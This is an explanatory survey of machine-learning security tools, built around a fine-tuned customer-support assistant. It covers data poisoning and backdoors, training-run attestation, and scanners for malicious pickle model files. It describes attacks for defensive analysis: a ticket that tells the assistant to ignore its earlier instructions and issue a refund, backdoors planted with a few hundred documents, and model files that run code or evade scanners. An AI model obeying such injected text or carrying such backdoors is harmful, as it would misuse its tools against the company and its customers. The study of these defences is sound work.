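# Security tools across the machine-learning lifecycle and shared formats for security evidence

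## What has to be secured in a machine-learning system, and what evidence do the tools leave?

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights are saved in a file, which other software loads to run the model on inputs from people or programs. An attacker can target the examples, the training process, the file, the surrounding code or the inputs, and no single security tool covers all of these.

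Suppose a company wants a customer-support assistant. It downloads an open-weight language model, whose weights anyone may copy, from a public model hub. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, in this case two years of old support tickets. Finally, it deploys the result as an assistant that can call internal tools to look up orders, read customer accounts and issue refunds. The company wrote very little of what it now runs, because people outside it made the base model and most of the libraries, and customers wrote the tickets.

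### Five stages, and other ways to divide the lifecycle

The work falls into five lifecycle stages: data, supply chain, training, deployment and monitoring.

At the data stage, the company collects, cleans and stores the tickets. The typical threat is poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. Here an attacker can do this by filing tickets, and may need only a small number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. The same number worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the work, says the result covers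 only simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. A typical tool at this stage is a data validator such as Great Expectations, which checks that records have the expected fields and values.

The supply chain stage covers whatever the company takes from others, especially the base model. OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a guide from an industry foundation for open-source security, describes an attacker who publishes a copy of a pre-trained model with a backdoor on a public hub for others to fine-tune. The backdoor can survive the fine-tuning. A model file can also contain code that runs when a program loads it, so the typical tool is a model scanner such as ModelScan, which inspects the file before it is loaded.

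At the training stage, the company fine-tunes the model itself, and the threat is that someone tampers with the run. In one of OpenSSF's scenarios, an insider swaps the starting weights for a subtly modified version just before a scheduled retraining, and the run proceeds normally. Experiment trackers such as MLflow record the data, code and settings that produced each model, which gives an investigator a starting point.

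Once the assistant is deployed to users, the typical threat is prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction although it arrived as material to process. A customer might write in a ticket that the assistant should ignore its earlier instructions and refund the purchase, which this assistant can do because it has a refund tool. Teams commonly use a runtime filter, which checks inputs or outputs and may block them. They can also run an attack-testing program such as Garak before release.

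Monitoring begins once the assistant is in use. Drift monitors such as Evidently compare recent inputs and outputs with an earlier baseline and raise an alert when the two diverge. An attacker can repeatedly send statistically extreme but harmless inputs until staff stop reading the alerts.

The term "poisoning" is ambiguous unless the stage is named. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), it may refer to pretraining data, a document store that the model searches, the descriptions of its tools, its memory, an evaluation benchmark or the monitoring logs. The stage matters because a validator that reads support tickets does nothing about a poisoned tool description.

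The division into five stages is a convenience. OpenSSF uses nine. ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also has five, but they are design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) has 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application.

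They draw a boundary wherever there is a material change in who can reach an activity, which artifacts (files or sets of files that the pipeline uses or produces) it exposes, or what kind of access leads to it. For example, they separate two kinds of training that most schemes merge. Supervised fine-tuning learns from pairs of instructions and responses, so an attacker needs to corrupt those pairs. Alignment, in their usage, learns from people's preferences between responses, so the attacker corrupts the rankings or the reward model trained on them. The two also differ in who has access, which files are involved and which defences apply. The support company does only supervised fine-tuning, but it inherits the results of its supplier's alignment work without seeing how the supplier did it.

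Earlier schemes did not clearly separate 13 of the 32 stages, including model signing, red teaming (deliberate attack by testers) and decommissioning. After a company retires a model, old access keys may still work, and a stranger may be able to claim the model's abandoned name on a hub. A five-stage scheme that ends with monitoring has no obvious place for these risks.

Batzolis and colleagues derived their boundaries from published literature and did not measure whether teams that use them catch more attacks. They call the rule a heuristic and do not claim that theirs are the only possible boundaries. The scheme reaches 53 items with the units they add for operations and governance. They acknowledge this burden by suggesting that organisations start with only the four layers and the three handoffs of responsibility between them. Tools can also span such boundaries. For example, OpenSSF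 lists SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, at all nine of its stages.

### Why ordinary security tools miss part of the system

Much of a machine-learning system is ordinary software and fails in the same ways as other software. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) sorted 529 entries from the public catalogue of known software flaws and placed 226 (42.7%) in the model layer and 38 (7.2%) in the data layer. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) describes the ShadowRay incident, in which weak authentication let attackers seize computing resources and take data, and a misconfiguration that exposed credentials to the code repositories of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. Vulnerability scanners and access controls address these problems. But a catalogue of flaws in software projects does not include poisoned datasets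 or backdoored weights, and the usual tools have several difficulties with those.

Nobody can read a model's weights as they read source code. A reviewer may find the line in a program that sends passwords to an outside server, but a weights file contains only numbers, often billions of them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source software. According to OpenSSF, tools that try to explain a model's decisions are still limited in their ability to reveal hidden backdoors.

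A model's behaviour also depends on data, so an attacker can change what it does without changing its code. In an OpenSSF example, a pipeline draws equally from two data sources until an insider edits the configuration file so that 70% comes from the less carefully curated one. The data itself is unchanged and every record has already passed validation, so standard checks may not detect the attack. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, can also turn a model that looked harmless at full precision into a harmful one, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite. A test of the original model is then weak evidence about the quantized version that is deployed.

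Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an input check cannot reliably distinguish a customer's complaint from an attacker's command. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not fully protect against prompt injection, and suggest that designers may assume it can happen when they plan a system. For the support assistant, this would mean limiting what the refund tool can do, however good the filter is.

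Finally, test results are statistical. Suppose that an attack works once in 1,000 independent attempts on average. A tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 74% chance (0.999 to the power of 300) of seeing no success, and may well report a clean result. An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenSSF notes more generally that many defences in this field are only probabilistic, which favours an adversary who can keep trying. Conventional tests can miss bugs too, but a conventional bug usually has a fix that removes it, whereas retraining a model may only make the bad behaviour rarer. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that, as long as a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that can trigger it. They still recommend testing, because it closes off many attacks and makes the rest harder.

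### Evidence, sorted by the question it answers

Security evidence is a recorded, checkable statement about a system's security. For example, a scan report qualifies if it identifies the scanned file, the tool and its version, and the date. Because every tool reports differently, it helps to sort the evidence by the question it is used to answer.

| Question | Kind of evidence | Example from the support assistant |
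|---|---|---|
| What is in the system? | An inventory, or bill of materials | A list of the base model, the ticket dataset and every software library |
| Where did it come from? | A provenance record or a signature | The publisher of the base model, and the run that produced the fine-tuned weights |
| What is wrong with it? | A finding: one problem that one tool reports about one thing it examined | A known flaw in an image-processing library |
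| Does that matter here? | An exploitability statement | The assistant handles only text and never calls the faulty function |
| What did it do in use? | A log event | The assistant issued a refund at 14:02, and a filter blocked a second one |

The answers depend on each other. A team without an inventory cannot tell whether it runs a library that has a newly announced flaw. Without an exploitability statement, the team may spend a week patching code that the assistant never reaches. An empty list of findings may mean that the file is clean or that the scanner could not parse its format.

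Some evidence becomes useful only long after developers record it. ETSI expects that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all. It therefore asks them to document where public training data came from, ideally with each page's URL and when they collected the data. If someone later reports that a website was poisoned, they can check whether they used its data.

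### Digest, signature, attestation and provenance

Four ideas connect a piece of evidence to the thing it describes, and a file containing only the five letters "hello" is enough to explain them. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns this file into a 64-character digest that begins 2cf24dba. If the h is capitalized, the digest begins 185f8db3 instead. The calculation works the same way on a model file of many gigabytes. No one has published a practical method for making two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest can serve as a name for a file's exact contents.

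ETSI requires developers to release such digests for the model components they share. A digest alone offers limited protection, because someone who can replace the file on a download page can often replace the digest printed next to it. OpenSSF therefore advises encrypting digests or sending them through a different channel.

A signature addresses this by tying the digest to a key. Suppose Maria publishes the "hello" file and signs its digest with her private key, which only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that her key signed exactly this file. The recipient has to do this check and has to know that Maria should be the signer. Even then, the signature shows only who signed the file, so the check would also succeed if Maria had signed a backdoored model.

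An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that something is true of an artifact identified by its digest. For example, Maria's build server might sign a statement that the file with digest 2cf24dba passed a certain scanner on 4 May. Any later change to the statement breaks the signature, but readers still have to trust the signer that the statement is true. OpenSSF notes that a person could lie or make a mistake about a model's test score. It proposes running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware, which then issues an attestation that links the model, the test dataset and the score.

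Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and which steps and inputs produced it. For the small file, the record might be that a script made the file 2cf24dba by converting the text of the file 185f8db3 to lower case. If the machine that ran the script signs this record, the signed record is a provenance attestation.

The support company needs a provenance record as soon as it fine-tunes the base model. The publisher's signature and the scanner's report both refer to the base model's digest. Fine-tuning writes new weights with a new digest, which neither the signature nor the report covers. The provenance record links the two files by listing the digests of the base model and the ticket dataset as inputs to the run. If somebody later finds a backdoor in the base model, the company can search its records for that model's digest and find every model it built from it.

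## Which tools protect the data and the training run, and what can they prove?

Staff at the support company keep changing the ticket collection by deleting duplicates, masking names and adding last month's cases, so "the ticket dataset" soon refers to several different sets of files. The company needs a way to name each version before anyone can say which one trained the assistant.

### Naming and describing a dataset

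Data versioning tools provide these names. lakeFS, for example, applies the methods of Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, to large collections of stored files. It gives the exact state of the files an identifier that a training job can record. Patel and colleagues add that versioning lets a team return to an earlier state if a model's performance drops.

A digest can also identify a version, even outside the company's own systems. To identify a dataset of many files with one digest, a program can hash each file, list the digests in a manifest and then hash the manifest.

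Neither method can detect a problem that was there from the start. If an attacker files a malicious ticket through the ordinary web form, it becomes part of the first version, and the digest covers it like any other ticket. According to *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), lakeFS fits into a company's own pipeline but does not help later users of the data verify its origin.

Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is meant for those later users. The publisher describes the dataset in a machine-readable file that accompanies the data. This file can give the dataset's licence and creator, the address and digest of each data file, and the meaning of each field in a record. Training software can use the description to load the data without custom code and to check that a downloaded file matches its listed digest. But the format has no means of detecting a false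 description, so a Croissant file that wrongly describes every ticket as genuine customer correspondence is still valid.

The tickets also contain personal data, which a model may memorise and later repeat. Detectors such as Microsoft's Presidio take in text and return the position and type of each suspected item, with a confidence score, so that another program can mask it. They typically combine fixed patterns with models that recognise names. Patterns suit card numbers, which have a known length and a check digit. Names are harder to detect, and a phrase such as "the only vet in the village" can identify someone without including a name. These detectors do not protect against poisoning, because a malicious ticket need not contain personal data.

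### Screening for poisoned examples

Poisoned examples are hard to find because each one may look ordinary. Researchers therefore look for traces the examples leave as a group, or for their effect on the model.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for outliers among labelled images. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect dataset and extracts its internal representation of each image, a long list of numbers. The method then tries to rebuild each list as a weighted average of the lists for trusted, clean images with the same label. For a clean dog picture, the lists for other dog pictures can account for most of its list. If many pictures labelled "dog" leave the same unexplained remainder, they may share an attacker's trigger. The method outputs a list of images to remove.

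They tested the method on twelve backdoor attacks and three standard image datasets, but used three of the attacks on only one dataset because those attacks did not work well enough on the others. On each dataset, average recall (the share of poisoned images that the method flagged) was above 99.5%, and the average false-positive rate (the share of clean images flagged by mistake) was below 2%. Each of eight rival detectors failed (recall below 80%) on at least one attack in every dataset. One rival found at least 85% of the poisoned images in eight of the nine attacks on the Tiny ImageNet dataset but none in the ninth, so a good average gives little assurance to a defender who does not know which attack to expect.

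When poison is rare, even a low false-positive rate can flag as many clean images as poisoned ones. The CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 training images, and in one test 500 of them carried a trigger. At the measured rates, the method would flag about 491 of these along with about 505 clean images. Losing those clean images may be acceptable, since they are only about 1% of the dataset. After Yang and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. When they deleted the same number of images at random, the attacks still succeeded about 60% of the time or more.

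The method needs trusted examples (30 per class in these tests) and assumes that the attacker targets a single class. The support tickets have no classes, so the company could not use the method without adapting it.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that screens pairs of images and text before training, without class labels or trusted examples. They reason that a small set of poisoned pairs can redirect a model only if the pairs reinforce one another, so they probably have something in common, such as a phrase that recurs beside unrelated pictures. The filter ranks all the pairs on six measures of such patterns and looks for pairs near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Of the competing methods, the one that caught the most poisoned examples removed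 46.9% of them and 23.0% of the clean ones.

Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. In one configuration, the filter caught 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time, slightly more often than with no filter. In another attack, the filter missed the poison at all four rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tried. This is a serious weakness because the 250 documents that sufficed in Davies and Gal's experiments were a far smaller share of the training data. The filter also discarded 5–10% of the examples in clean single-source datasets and 20% of those in a clean mixture, so a flagged example is weak evidence that anyone attacked the dataset.

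Influence-based screening instead judges training examples by their effect on the model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applies it to models that summarise documents. The method fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, then estimates, for each training example, how the model's error on 1,000 clean documents would change if that example had slightly more weight in training. The fifth of the dataset with the largest estimated effects goes through a second round of checks for summaries with the wrong sentiment, toxic language, factual errors or demographic bias. The output is again a list of suspects. The influence calculation took 14 minutes for the smaller models and about three hours for the larger ones, and it requires access to the model's weights.

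The tests covered nine models on six datasets. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the reported precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) was 86–96% and recall was 84–94%. The recall figures probably cover only the examples that reached the second round, because that round received 71–86% of the poison. If so, the whole procedure found roughly 60–80% of it. An attacker who knew about the defence could evade more detection by mixing examples of high, medium and low influence, which reduced recall from 90.4% to 73.8%.

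The second round also covers only the kinds of harm its designers chose. A ticket that trains the assistant to approve a refund whenever a customer uses a certain phrase could be polite, accurate and unbiased, and would pass all four checks.

The test closest to the company's situation, a small text dataset that outsiders contribute to, had the worst results. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found none of 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. The company can reasonably screen for careless attacks, but a clean result is not evidence that the tickets are safe.

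### Recording a training run for an outsider

Suppose the company has settled on a version of the dataset, and a business customer wants evidence that the assistant was trained only on that version. The company's MLflow log will not convince a sceptic, because the company could change it. Spoczynski and colleagues observe that experiment trackers typically provide only unauthenticated records. The customer therefore needs evidence from a source independent of the company.

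Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, make the training platform the witness. Their open-source prototype produces a signed AI-BOM, a bill of materials that also lists models and datasets, for every job it runs. A job proceeds as follows:

1. The developer uploads a base model, a dataset and settings such as the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The platform accepts no scripts and offers no remote access, so the developer cannot run other code during training.
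2. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker, which downloads the inputs and runs a pre-approved training program inside a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.
3. The worker records the settings, the container image and the computing resources used.
4. After training, the worker computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the trained model and its performance metrics.
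5. It puts these digests into an attestation in the in-toto format and signs it.
6. It generates an AI-BOM in CycloneDX, one of the two main open formats for bills of materials. The AI-BOM refers to the attestation, and the worker signs it as well.
7. It uploads the results to storage that only the platform can write to.

The customer can later send the platform a model file together with the attestation. The platform recomputes the file's digest and compares it with the recorded one. If the company had replaced the model after training, the digests would differ. The platform can also check the AI-BOM and its attestation together, the attestation alone, or every stored file that the attestation lists.

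In tests on a single machine with a consumer graphics card, producing the AI-BOM took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. This was about 3% of the total time for a 13-second job and less than 0.2% for one of nearly four minutes. The AI-BOM files were small compared with the datasets and models. The test jobs were small, and hashing takes longer as files grow, so producing an AI-BOM for a large language model would take more than 0.4 seconds.

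There is less evidence on security. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts, but they support this by listing a countermeasure for each class of threat and give no counts of attempted and detected tampering. For files changed after signing, the claim follows from how digests and signatures work. It is less certain for attacks on the platform itself, such as a program that escapes from its container.

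The prototype is also limited to classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) on images and tables, using the TensorFlow library. The support company could not use it to fine-tune its language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept these limits because a developer who could run arbitrary code on a worker might falsify the record.

### Using the processor as the witness

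Trusted execution environments, the protected areas of hardware that OpenSSF proposes for model evaluations, avoid this restriction. Even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter a computation inside one. The processor also signs a report that includes a digest of the code it loaded. An outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then checks that the digest matches a program whose behaviour they know. The developer can choose the program, as long as the outsider is willing to inspect it or trust someone who has.

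*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel's SGX technology to run programs in a protected area. A training program there takes in the dataset, the model's architecture and the training settings. It outputs the trained model and a signed statement containing digests that tie the model to those inputs. Other programs can attest the model's accuracy on a test set, or the proportion of women in a dataset, without revealing the data to outsiders.

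The measurements and signature added at most 0.32% to training time compared with a run already inside SGX, so this figure excludes the time that SGX itself adds. The longest run, for a model with only two million parameters, took about two and a half days on an ordinary processor. Duddu and colleagues plan to support newer graphics processors that have their own protected environments, which would make larger models practical.

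Atlas covers more of the lifecycle. It uses Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, and creates a signed record each time a pipeline transforms an artifact. Each record contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to the original data. Atlas stores the records in a log that makes later changes detectable. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT, Spoczynski and colleagues measured a training overhead below 8%. They also report that attestation remains difficult for graphics processors, on which most large models are trained.

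Vandendriessche and colleagues give three main reasons for not building on such hardware. The first is that it costs money and ties users to particular suppliers. This objection is fair, and the difficulty with graphics processors strengthens it.

Their second objection is that these systems assume nearly perfect isolation, although researchers have repeatedly found side channels in SGX and TDX. A side channel leaks information indirectly, for instance through the time an operation takes. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis. Duddu and colleagues correctly reply that leaked training data would not make an attestation false. But they concede that a leaked signing key could, and they rely on the manufacturer to prevent such a leak. With that key, an attacker could sign a report about a training run that never happened.

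The third objection is that neither system produces a standard AI-BOM, so tools that read CycloneDX would need a converter to use the results. Vandendriessche and colleagues go further and call Laminator's format proprietary, which seems too strong. The format is not closed, and it follows the structure of the model descriptions on Hugging Face, a widely used model hub. Atlas uses C2PA, an open format first developed to record the origin of photographs and video.

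AIBoMGen requires a good deal of trust too. The prototype signs everything with a single key that the platform manages, so anyone who controls the platform or steals the key can issue a validly signed record of a false history. It has no alerts for suspicious activity. The support company would have to upload its customers' tickets to the operator. By contrast, it could run Laminator on its own machine, and Atlas is designed to limit what an outside operator can see. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, and that operators could keep keys in dedicated security hardware.

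The choice therefore depends on whether the customer trusts a platform operator or a chip maker more. The two approaches can also be combined. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose running their worker inside a trusted execution environment later, with the same AI-BOM format.

### An accurate record of a poisoned model

None of these systems can show whether the training data was good. Suppose an attacker files 250 malicious tickets and the company trains a model on them through AIBoMGen. The platform hashes the dataset, observes the run and signs the result. Every later check succeeds because the record is accurate, but the model still has a backdoor. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format will evade their platform. Similarly, Duddu and colleagues note that an attestation can confirm that a privacy-preserving training method ran, but not that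 its programmers implemented it correctly.

Attesting the model's accuracy would not help much either, since a backdoored model can behave normally until the trigger appears. A more promising step would be to run a poisoning screen inside the protected environment and sign its report. Laminator could in principle do this, because it can attest any property that a Python program can compute. The customer would then know that the company ran the screen on this dataset and did not alter the result. But the signature would not make the screen better at detecting poison. If the dataset contained too little poison for a filter like TraceGuard to detect, the customer would receive a genuine report on a dataset that was still poisoned.

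## How well do model scanners detect harmful model files, and why do they disagree?

Some model files run code as they load, so the support company could lose control of a machine before it sends its base model a prompt.

### Why loading a model can run code

Many of these files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. It is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them in order. Most only put a value, such as a number or text, on a stack. But some import a function from any library on the machine, and others call that function with values from the stack.

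A legitimate model may contain an object that Python cannot write out directly. The model file then names a function that recreates the object and supplies the data for it, and Python calls that function during loading. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command.

Safetensors, a newer format, stores only numbers and metadata. A header gives the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, and the weights follow. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so reading the file does not run an attacker's program. The weights can still contain a backdoor, and the code that defines the model's architecture has to come from somewhere else.

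Some formats lie between these two. Keras, another machine-learning library, describes a model's layers in JSON, a text format for data, and builds them from that description. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, a similar format for the scikit-learn library. Each let a model file run arbitrary code, although both projects present the affected loading methods as safer than pickle. When the team reported one of the flaws, Google's security staff replied that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The developers have since fixed the vulnerabilities.

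Pickle remains common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In March 2025, about 45% of them contained a pickle model and 21% offered no other format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure suggests that new projects are moving away from pickle, but it excludes the older models that people still download.

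The support company would probably find its base model in the safetensors format, since publishers of large language models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 use it. But Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of these models whose publishers had added a pickle file containing the training settings.

### Four ways to guard against a harmful file

The most common scanners read a pickle file's instructions without executing them and check the functions it imports against a list of forbidden ones. ModelScan and PickleScan work mainly this way. This method is fast, but the list is never complete. Trail of Bits, a security company, points out in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library. The list also causes false alarms, because many functions that are useful to attackers have legitimate uses.

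Fickling, Trail of Bits' scanner, keeps a list of allowed functions instead of forbidden ones and rejects any file that imports anything else. This blocks new attack functions by default, but it also blocks every harmless function missing from the list.

Restricted loading applies an allowlist while a file is being opened. PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, follows a pickle file's instructions but imports only functions on a short PyTorch list. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which classes and functions a legitimate model of a given type would need. If a file tries to import anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops only if the program tries to use it, so a model can still load when the unexpected item is, for example, leftover training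 metadata.

The fourth approach is to run the model in isolation and observe what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which loads the model and, for most formats, gives it an artificial input. Meanwhile, a monitor in the Linux kernel records the model's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or contact a server. Loading a model can produce thousands of these calls, so ModelShield tags the loading operation and follows the tag through every process the operation starts. It then compares the tagged calls with 195 attack patterns.

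One ModelShield pattern covers a program that reads a private key, connects to an outside address and sends data there. ModelShield generally does not raise an alarm if a program only reads the key, because ordinary software sometimes opens sensitive files. This reduces false alarms, but an attack has to get fairly far before ModelShield detects it. Its median analysis takes 12.3 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan and 0.07 seconds for PickleScan.

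### Results on the PickleBall test set

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 benign and 84 malicious pickle models to test PickleBall, and Ali and Case later ran more tools on the same files. The table combines both sets of results. For the two restricted loaders, a false alarm is a benign model that would not load or did not work properly.

| Tool | Approach | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Missed | False alarms (of 252) |
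|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Mainly forbidden list | 79 | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and other rules | 82 | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Allowed list | 2 | 82 | 252 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Restricted loading | 84 | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loading | 84 | 0 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Observation at run time | 44 | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Observation at run time | 47 | 37 | 0 |

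ModelScan almost certainly raised 16 false alarms in Kellas and colleagues' test. Kellas and colleagues report 16 in their table, though they write in one sentence that there were none, and Ali and Case also counted 16 when they repeated the test. The alarms came from one forbidden function, `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object and is routinely used by benign models.

List-based scanners missed some malicious files because the files used functions that were not on the scanners' lists. They missed others because the files brought in harmful code indirectly, so it did not appear in the instructions the scanners read. In one case, the scanner stopped reading too early. Fickling did very poorly because it could not read PyTorch's archive files and crashed on some instructions.

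ModelShield appears to miss 44% of malicious files, but Ali and Case went through all 37 misses and found that many of the files did no harm:

- 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as malicious. Of these, 16 only printed a message.
- Nine needed something that the test machine lacked. Four were written for Windows and five required missing software packages. ModelShield detected those five once the packages were installed.
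- Four failed before they could do anything, because of programming errors or missing files.
- One contained no malicious code and had the wrong label. Qin and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about this file.

Ali and Case conclude that ModelShield recognised every attack it observed. That fairly describes its pattern matching, but users care whether the whole system would have stopped the file. Excluding the 28 files that were mislabelled, broken or inactive, ModelShield caught 47 of 56 (84%), or 52 (93%) with the extra packages. The four Windows files are real misses for anyone who uses Windows. There is also a good argument for flagging a model that only prints a message, because its author has shown that they can run code on the user's machine, and the next version may do something worse.

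ModelShield raised no false alarms in 252 files, which is a good result, but its true false-alarm rate may be above zero. If it wrongly flagged 1.2% of benign files, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of this size.

### Why the same scanner scores differently elsewhere

Qin and colleagues tested three of these scanners on 706 other benign models, most of which lacked a valid scan result on Hugging Face. PickleScan managed to scan 697 and flagged 177 of them (25.4%), four times its rate in Ali and Case's test. Fickling flagged 99.6% of those it scanned. The team then added the PickleBall files and a few new attacks to make a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models, with these results:

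| Tool | Files scanned (of 1,051) | False-positive rate | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

Differences in the models tested explain only part of the disagreement. PickleScan's 28.7% amounts to about 272 false alarms, of which 177 came from the new models. It must therefore have flagged about 95 of the benign models taken from the PickleBall set, where Ali and Case counted 16. The two teams probably defined an alarm differently. PickleScan can report an import as either dangerous or unknown, and Qin and colleagues seem to have counted both. This would also explain why they found no misses where Ali and Case found five, since counting both flags more malicious files as well as more benign ones.

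The percentages in the second table also leave out every file that a scanner failed to process. ModelScan's 4.9% excludes 218 files, about a fifth of the benchmark, on which it gave no verdict. A machine-learning library can open seven of the malicious files that none of the three older scanners could process. If we count these failed scans as misses, PickleScan's recall falls from 100% to at most 92%. A company that lets a file through whenever its scanner raises no alarm should use the lower figure. A company that blocks unscanned files can use the higher one but will have more files to check by hand.

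The choice of benign models also matters, because an allowed list works well for the libraries its authors had in mind. The weights-only loader blocked 95 (37.7%) of the benign models in the PickleBall set, all from four of the set's 16 libraries. Kellas and colleagues had deliberately looked for libraries that add their own features to standard model types, so their set was unusually hard for this loader. By comparison, 15.4% of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories they surveyed contained a model that the loader would refuse.

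Software upgrades may also cause a scanner to flag clean models that it would have passed a year earlier. *open sourcing modelaudit*, by ModelAudit's maker Promptfoo, explains that upgrading Python or a library changes the instructions in a saved model.

Fickling's results depend heavily on its settings. Trail of Bits reports that it caught all the malicious files in a test and passed 99% of the clean ones, almost the reverse of the results above. That test used a list of allowed imports that users have to switch on, based on 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories. Qin and colleagues tested the default list, which permits only a few basic Python types. Trail of Bits made its malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones, and took the clean ones from the same hub as the files behind the list, so its figures may be too optimistic for unusual models. These differences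 do not explain why Ali and Case found that Fickling missed 82 of the 84 malicious files, while Qin and colleagues found that it missed about one of nearly the same set. The two teams probably used different versions of Fickling or handled scanning errors differently.

Perhaps the most important difference is the source of the malicious files. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 in the PickleBall set, so it barely tests whether a scanner can detect attacks that no scanner had yet detected. Ali and Case also used ModelShield to scan 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, and it found 41 malicious ones. ModelScan detected only 12 of these (29%), although it had caught 89% of the older set. PickleScan detected 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. ModelShield's own score of 41 doesn't measure its detection rate, because the set consists of the files it detected.

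Judging by their names, most of the 41 were demonstrations uploaded to show that scanners can be bypassed, and 35 had no recorded downloads. They are a poor sample of ordinary malware, but they do show what happens when someone designs a file to evade a particular scanner. Any serious attacker can do this, since several of these scanners are free to download. At least one of the 41 was a real attack, which opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine. It stayed on the hub for three days and received 108 downloads before ModelShield detected it. Its repository supposedly held a language model that needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes.

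### Looking at how a function is used

Most of these scanners classify functions by name, so they cannot distinguish a harmless use of `getattr` from a harmful one. *SafePickle* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes a machine-learning classifier that uses more features of the file. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, instead tries to determine what each function is for.

DITTO lets the machine-learning library open the file as usual, but intercepts the pickle instructions before Python runs them and simulates them instead. When the file would import or call a function that is not on PyTorch's allowed list, DITTO records the step without carrying it out. It then discards the steps unrelated to these functions, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average, and uses a language model to check whether the remaining steps look like the normal rebuilding of a model.

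In one benign image-recognition model, for instance, `getattr` only fetched a standard method from one of the model's own layers, according to the record. All three older scanners flagged this model, but DITTO passed it. Across three runs on the benchmark, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and raised about seven false alarms per run. When Qin and colleagues removed the step that shortens the record, false alarms rose to 50.

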